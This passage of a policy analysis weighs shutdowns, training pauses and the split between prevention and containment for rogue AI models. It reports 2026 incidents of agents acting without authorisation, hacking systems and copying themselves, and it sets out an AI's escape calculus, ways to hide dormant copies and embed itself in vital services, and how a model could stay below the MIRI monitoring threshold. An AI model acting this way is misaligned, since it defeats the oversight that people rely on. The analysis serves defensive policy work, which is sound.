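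Some delay is sensible. Acting at once on the 3% alarm has an expected net benefit of $15 billion. Suppose one more day would show whether the threat is real, and officials would order the shutdown only if it is. Even if the delay reduced the chance of success from 50% to 40%, waiting would have an expected net benefit of about $35 billion, because officials would avoid a needless shutdown in 97 of every 100 such alarms. Acting at once is better only if the day's delay would reduce the chance of success to below about 18%.

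The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a day would settle the question. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had warning signs for about eight weeks. Gruetzemacher also expects that officials may be unable to verify an incident quickly with high confidence. If each day brings no answer, officials who follow this argument would keep waiting while the model spreads and a shutdown becomes less likely to work. To limit the delay, they could set a deadline when they decide to wait and specify what finding, such as an increase in the number of hosts, would lead them to act sooner.

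### Does the cost deter officials?

One argument about shutdowns is that their cost will deter officials from ordering them. Gruetzemacher makes a separate argument that a credible cut-off could deter an AI system from trying to escape control.

There is no direct evidence on how officials would behave, but a few cases suggest that cost alone does not stop them. In 2020, once people were visibly dying of COVID-19, governments closed large parts of their economies at a cost far above $30 billion. US officials issued the June 2026 export order to Anthropic, although most of the immediate cost fell on Anthropic, whose customers could turn to competitors. In the RAND exercises, every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents, but by then 26 people had died.

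Officials therefore seem likely to accept a high cost after visible harm, but much less likely to accept it on a 3% estimate. This is a serious problem for containment because the best time to act is before the model has spread. Lower costs and evidence that the shutdown works would both help. In the decision rule, raising the chance of success from 10% to 50% has the same effect as cutting the cost by 80%.

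### Could a cut-off deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system planning to take control would face greater uncertainty if governments could contain it and society could withstand the containment measures. The threat of containment has to be credible, and it is less so when the measures would badly hurt the public, because leaders may not use them. Making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient would make leaders more willing to act, and an AI system would know this. The argument applies only to a system that deliberately resists control.

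The threat of a cut-off deters a model only if the model thinks officials are likely enough to use it. Suppose a model values a successful escape at 100, continued work under human control at 10 and a failed attempt at 0. It should then attempt to escape if it sees more than a 10% chance of success. If that chance is 30% when officials don't use the cut-off and 5% when they do, the threat deters the model only if it believes officials are more than 80% likely to act. An expensive shutdown that officials will probably postpone doesn't reach that threshold, while a cheap targeted cut-off might.

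The argument is weakest for a model with little to lose. If a model expects its developer to replace it next month, it might value continued work at only 1, and a 2% chance of escape would be enough to justify an attempt. Gruetzemacher acknowledges systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. Developers replace their models often, so this could be the normal situation.

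A model might also respond to the threat of a shutdown by hiding better or storing dormant copies before it acts. It could make a shutdown more damaging by embedding itself in services that people can't do without, so that officials would be more reluctant to order one.

The incidents of 2026 don't support the case for deterrence, because Anthropic's models explained away the evidence that their targets were real. A model that doesn't believe its actions are real has no reason to fear the response. Deterrence might work on a more calculating model, but a government shouldn't count it as a benefit when deciding whether to build a cut-off.

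### What a training pause costs by comparison

Pausing training immediately costs much less than shutting down inference, because existing services keep running. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some reinforcement learning in 2026 after unauthorized actions by their agents, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause in high-risk training lasted several weeks. OpenAI paused work in August, according to *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, 2026). Its revenue that quarter was still nearly 50% higher than in the previous one, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). These pauses were partial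 and voluntary, and a long compulsory one would be harder on the companies.

The main immediate cost of halting training is idle equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a representative campus. If the equipment lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $15 million. Idling ten such campuses would waste about $150 million a day, roughly a twentieth of the daily cost of the illustrative inference shutdown. The loss would be smaller if the owners used the chips to serve customers instead.

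A long pause would also delay better models and could frighten investors. If it ended the data center boom, Furman's half-point fall in growth would cost more than the ten-day shutdown. A short pause is cheaper but does almost nothing to stop a model that is already running. If a month's pause at one campus cost $450 million and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the model, the decision rule would justify it only if the probability of catastrophe were at least 15%.

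### Making a shutdown cheaper

Exempting vital services would save the most money with the fewest exceptions. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks down Parametrix's estimate by sector: healthcare lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion. Sparing healthcare and air travel would have avoided about half the total loss. An AI shutdown may hit different sectors hardest, since the CrowdStrike failure affected Windows computers of every kind.

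Each exemption also leaves machines running that a rogue model could use. As with an exemption for older chips, even 1% of the world's AI capacity would be far more than the model needs. A model could break into an exempt hospital network before the emergency, especially if the list of exemptions were public. Governments should therefore exempt particular jobs on particular machines rather than whole organizations, and limit each job to a known model and a fixed number of chips, with no general internet access.

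Fallbacks make a shutdown less disruptive without keeping so many chips running. A hospital could keep paper forms and staff who know how to use them, and a bank could keep the older software that its AI agents replaced. A second AI provider is a poor fallback because a broad shutdown would stop both providers. A small model on an isolated local computer would keep working, but somebody would have to check that computer too, since a rogue model might have reached it before it was disconnected. Companies should also practice running without AI for a day, because the Amazon outage exposed dependencies that customers' backup plans had missed.

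Officials can also narrow the shutdown. They might cut off only unidentified customers, which would spare most large employers but miss a rogue model using a stolen account. They might slow all inference to a tenth of its normal speed, which would keep urgent services running but also leave the rogue model a tenth of its capacity. Or they might close and search one region at a time, so that customers could move their work elsewhere. The model could move too, so operators would have to block transfers of large files between regions until the search ended.

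## Whether to put prevention of training runs before containment of existing models

Governments have a limited number of engineers and inspectors, and limited legislative time, to devote to dangerous AI models. They can divide these between prevention, which means blocking or slowing the training runs that might produce such a model, and containment, which means keeping an existing model from escaping, spreading or getting more machines. Most published plans put prevention first.

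### The case for prevention

Large training runs are few, slow and conspicuous. The illustrative 1-trillion-parameter model needs about 2,900 chips for 90 days to train but only 16 chips to run. An inspector therefore has three months to find a training cluster about 180 times as large as the one needed to run the model.

This advantage is greatest for the largest runs. A cluster of 2,900 H100s draws about 3 megawatts, and satellites may miss sites below 10 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. The illustrative model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so after two years at that rate a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce an equally capable one. About 320 chips could do that in 90 days. Visibility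 is therefore a good reason to act early, but the runs needed to reach any given level of ability will become harder to see.

Another reason for prevention is that nobody can recall weights once they spread. A developer could still train a dangerous model and guard its weights, so this is partly an argument for better security. But the security assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at a level that would not stop skilled government hackers. A leaked model may also become more dangerous later. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that escaped agents might keep improving themselves for months or years before they could do great harm. They are highly uncertain whether rapid self-improvement will happen, but if it does, testing a model before it leaks will not show how dangerous it could become.

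Barnett and colleagues warn that later control is more invasive and may fail, which is the most important argument for deciding the order of work. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should stop development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett worked on both papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so the two papers aren't independent support.

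Their prevention plan is also intrusive. It would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. The plan would also restrict AI research and check on the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Containment would require further checks, such as who rents a few servers and which finished model they run, but it would add less intrusion to this plan than to today's light regulation.

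### Training that consists mostly of inference

Training now includes a great deal of inference, so inspectors can't ignore inference, which makes prevention harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each task, and the developer trains it on some of them. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so if a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation takes about 10 of every 13 FLOP, or 77%.

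Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, and that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. A company could generate such data at one site, where the work would look like running a model for customers, and adjust the weights at another. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning and self-play as training, so their legal cap should cover much of this work. But an inspector who saw only the second site would miss most of the computation.

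Existing models also speed up the development of new ones by doing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A cap on training FLOP doesn't account for this help.

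Anyone who wants to enforce a training cap will need records of inference as well as training. Keeping these records makes prevention more expensive than it first appears, but they would also help officials find a rogue copy.

### The case for containment

Preventing training runs cannot help with models that already exist, some of which are quite capable. Scher and colleagues' November 2025 plan was written to stop development before dangerous models existed, and it would let people keep using current ones. Since then, models have broken into real companies' systems during tests and copied themselves in simplified experiments, which makes a general exemption for existing models harder to justify.

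Supporters of prevention can reply that future models will be more dangerous and harder to contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast assumes that capabilities keep advancing, so it is an argument for slowing development as well as for preparing to contain the resulting models.

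The political will for a halt may also come only after harm, when containment would be the first priority. Barnett and colleagues think an emergency may be necessary before governments are concerned enough to consider a halt. The Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which nobody was hurt, suggests that a near miss can have some effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a voluntary pause by one company is far from a binding international limit.

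Training caps also become less effective as algorithms improve. Regulators can lower a cap, but that doesn't affect models that developers trained legally under the old one. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would restrict research to prevent such sudden advances, but this restriction is one of the most intrusive parts of their plan and probably the hardest to enforce.

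Finally, some attempts at prevention will fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China agreement without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. They conclude that enforcement must be global, but their estimates also give a government reason to prepare for a model that someone else trains.

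Containment can also fail, and a government that trusts its ability to cut off a rogue model might allow a riskier training run than it otherwise would. RAND found that no global shutdown option is dependable, which is a good reason not to accept that extra risk.

### How the plans divide the effort

Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI. Two are their own, and the people behind the other three may not agree with the descriptions of their plans. The table adds the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

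| Plan | Main preventive measure | Effect on a model that already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Strict limits on training compute after an emergency | Responds to the emergency first, then may monitor or restrict inference |
| Chip Production Moratorium | A worldwide pause in making new AI chips | Leaves it the chips already in place |
| A Narrow Path | Training licenses and a ban on AI self-improvement, to hold off superintelligence for two decades | Could make it harder for the model to improve itself legally |
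| Keep the Future Human | Limits on compute, built into hardware, and greater legal liability | Could deny it permission to run on suitable chips |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Threats by states to sabotage each other's dangerous projects | Makes its weights harder to steal, but has little effect after a leak |
| MIRI draft agreement | A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Limits its further training and monitors larger clusters |

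Only Last-minute Wake-up begins with an emergency response. In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues suggest ways to slow a rogue model's spread, including some that don't involve compute. Online banks and freelance-work sites could require proof that a user is human, and governments could run publicity campaigns urging people not to help rogue AI systems. These measures would affect the income and human help that a model may need to rent machines.

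The Chip Production Moratorium, at the other extreme, has an advantage for prevention because rival countries can easily check whether advanced chip factories are running. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments act soon enough. But a rogue model that needs 4,600 chips would need only about one in every 4,400 sold by the end of 2025. The moratorium would stop the supply of chips it could use from growing, which would help over several years but hardly at all in an emergency.

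The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these plans, but its prevention rules can miss a small deployment. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any further training of models that exist when the agreement begins would count as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. The draft would monitor only sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the illustrative model runs on exactly 16 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and six months to reach 10^23. A rogue model could therefore run indefinitely at an unmonitored site and fine-tune itself there, since removing safety training or improving one skill takes much less compute than either limit.

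A larger deployment would have more trouble. The agreement treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. Sixteen separate pairs of servers running one operation would probably meet that definition, but inspectors would need customer records as well as a chip inventory to discover that the pairs were connected.

### Slowing development instead of halting it

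The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is more modest than any of these plans. Its signatories, 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time and did not call for an immediate pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Mowshowitz argues that without such groundwork, companies and governments may be unable to coordinate later or may have to use much worse methods. The same argument applies to preparing a cut-off.

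Amodei went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but proposes five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.
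2. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as a release.
3. Outside evaluators would have access to the company similar to an employee's.
4. A much stronger model would have to wait before helping to build the next one.
5. Regulators could block training or deployment if safety and security had not kept up with capability.

The waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days. Unlike a training cap, it restricts the use of a finished model, so it is a form of inference control inside the developer. Enforcing it requires knowing which model did which work. Records detailed enough to show that would also help expose an unmonitored copy.

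Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion eight weeks after the first warning signs, so a 60-day wait would have been just long enough to cover that period, and a 14-day wait would have ended about six weeks too soon. Neither would have prevented the incident, because the models were taking a hacking test and the wait covers only research that makes future models more capable. The developer also couldn't rely on a rogue model to follow the rule, so it would have to enforce the rule by controlling what the model can access.

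Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop building such models altogether. If six more generations of models separate us from a loss of control, and no progress happens during the waits, the total delay is 84 days. Häggström considers these assumptions optimistic. Under them, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own standard the law's waits might be long enough, but the voluntary 14-day wait clearly isn't. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

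Other critics doubt that companies should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", but supports Amodei on letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm. Their concern also applies to containment, because a developer whose model has escaped has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Relying on government inspectors or independent evaluators would therefore be safer than relying on the company's own reports.

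A slower pace can also help containment directly, by giving engineers who would otherwise be building the next model time to protect existing ones. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is weak evidence of how serious the issues were.

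### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures are worth building early because they help with both prevention and containment:

- Chip registers: an inspector can see who has enough hardware for a large training run, and an emergency official knows whom to call. Scher and colleagues measure only speed, which matters most for training, so a register that serves both aims would have to add memory.
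- Site monitoring: checks on undeclared work can expose either a forbidden training run or a rogue copy.
- Records of internal compute use: Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers be able to detect AI agents using large amounts of compute for unauthorized training, experiments or inference. A single system could cover all three, but it has to withstand agents that try to defeat it.
- Weight security: it keeps a dangerous model inside its developer and stops thieves from using the weights as a starting point for a more capable one.
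- Outside evaluators: they can check whether a developer is observing a pause and whether staff are investigating signs of an unauthorized copy.
- Liability: a company that must pay for harm has a reason to train cautiously and to guard the result. This works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could ever pay.

Scher and colleagues would register old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The same reasoning applies to containment.

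Other measures mainly serve one aim. Caps on training FLOP, inference-only hardware and limits on links between chips help prevent training runs. Customer checks on small rentals, searches for stray copies, cut-off drills and backup services help contain existing models. A government that funds only the preventive measures would have very little to use against a model that already exists.

Monitoring and security take a long time to build. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation. A government may therefore have to start work on containment while prevention still gets most of the money.

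### Where the next unit of effort should go

A simple comparison can help with the budget. Let f be the share of total risk that comes from models nobody has trained yet. Suppose one more unit of effort on prevention removes a fraction r of that share, while the same effort on containment removes a fraction c of the whole risk. Prevention is the better use if

r × f > c

If future models account for 80% of the risk, a unit of prevention has to remove at least 1.25 times as large a fraction of the risk it targets to match a unit of containment. If they account for 20%, it has to remove at least five times as large a fraction. These shares are invented, but they show how the case for containment strengthens once a dangerous model exists.

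The rule overstates the value of containment if future models are much harder to stop. If containment works only half as well against them and they still account for 80% of the risk, prevention is better whenever r is more than three-quarters of c. This is probably the best argument for putting prevention first while no dangerous model exists.

Any such rule can fail because officials may not know which condition they are in. A model that seems secure may have leaked weeks ago. If the traffic records can't rule out a leak, officials should start looking for outside copies while the developer investigates. A measure can also be more useful in one condition than in another, so the table gives the next priority and the work that should continue alongside it.

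| Condition | Better use of the next unit of effort | Work to continue |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous model yet | Prevention: register chips, monitor large sites and establish the power to block a training run | Improve weight security, and set up emergency contacts and tested cut-offs |
| One exists, held securely | Containment at the developer: guard the weights, account for all compute use and practice isolating clusters | Pause larger runs until the developer understands what went wrong |
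| Its weights have leaked to a few places | Containment outside: trace the copies, alert providers and check new customers across companies | Stop suspicious training that might produce a successor |
| Its weights are public | Containment of large deployments: combine customers' use across providers and secure neglected servers | Prevent the training or release of more dangerous models |
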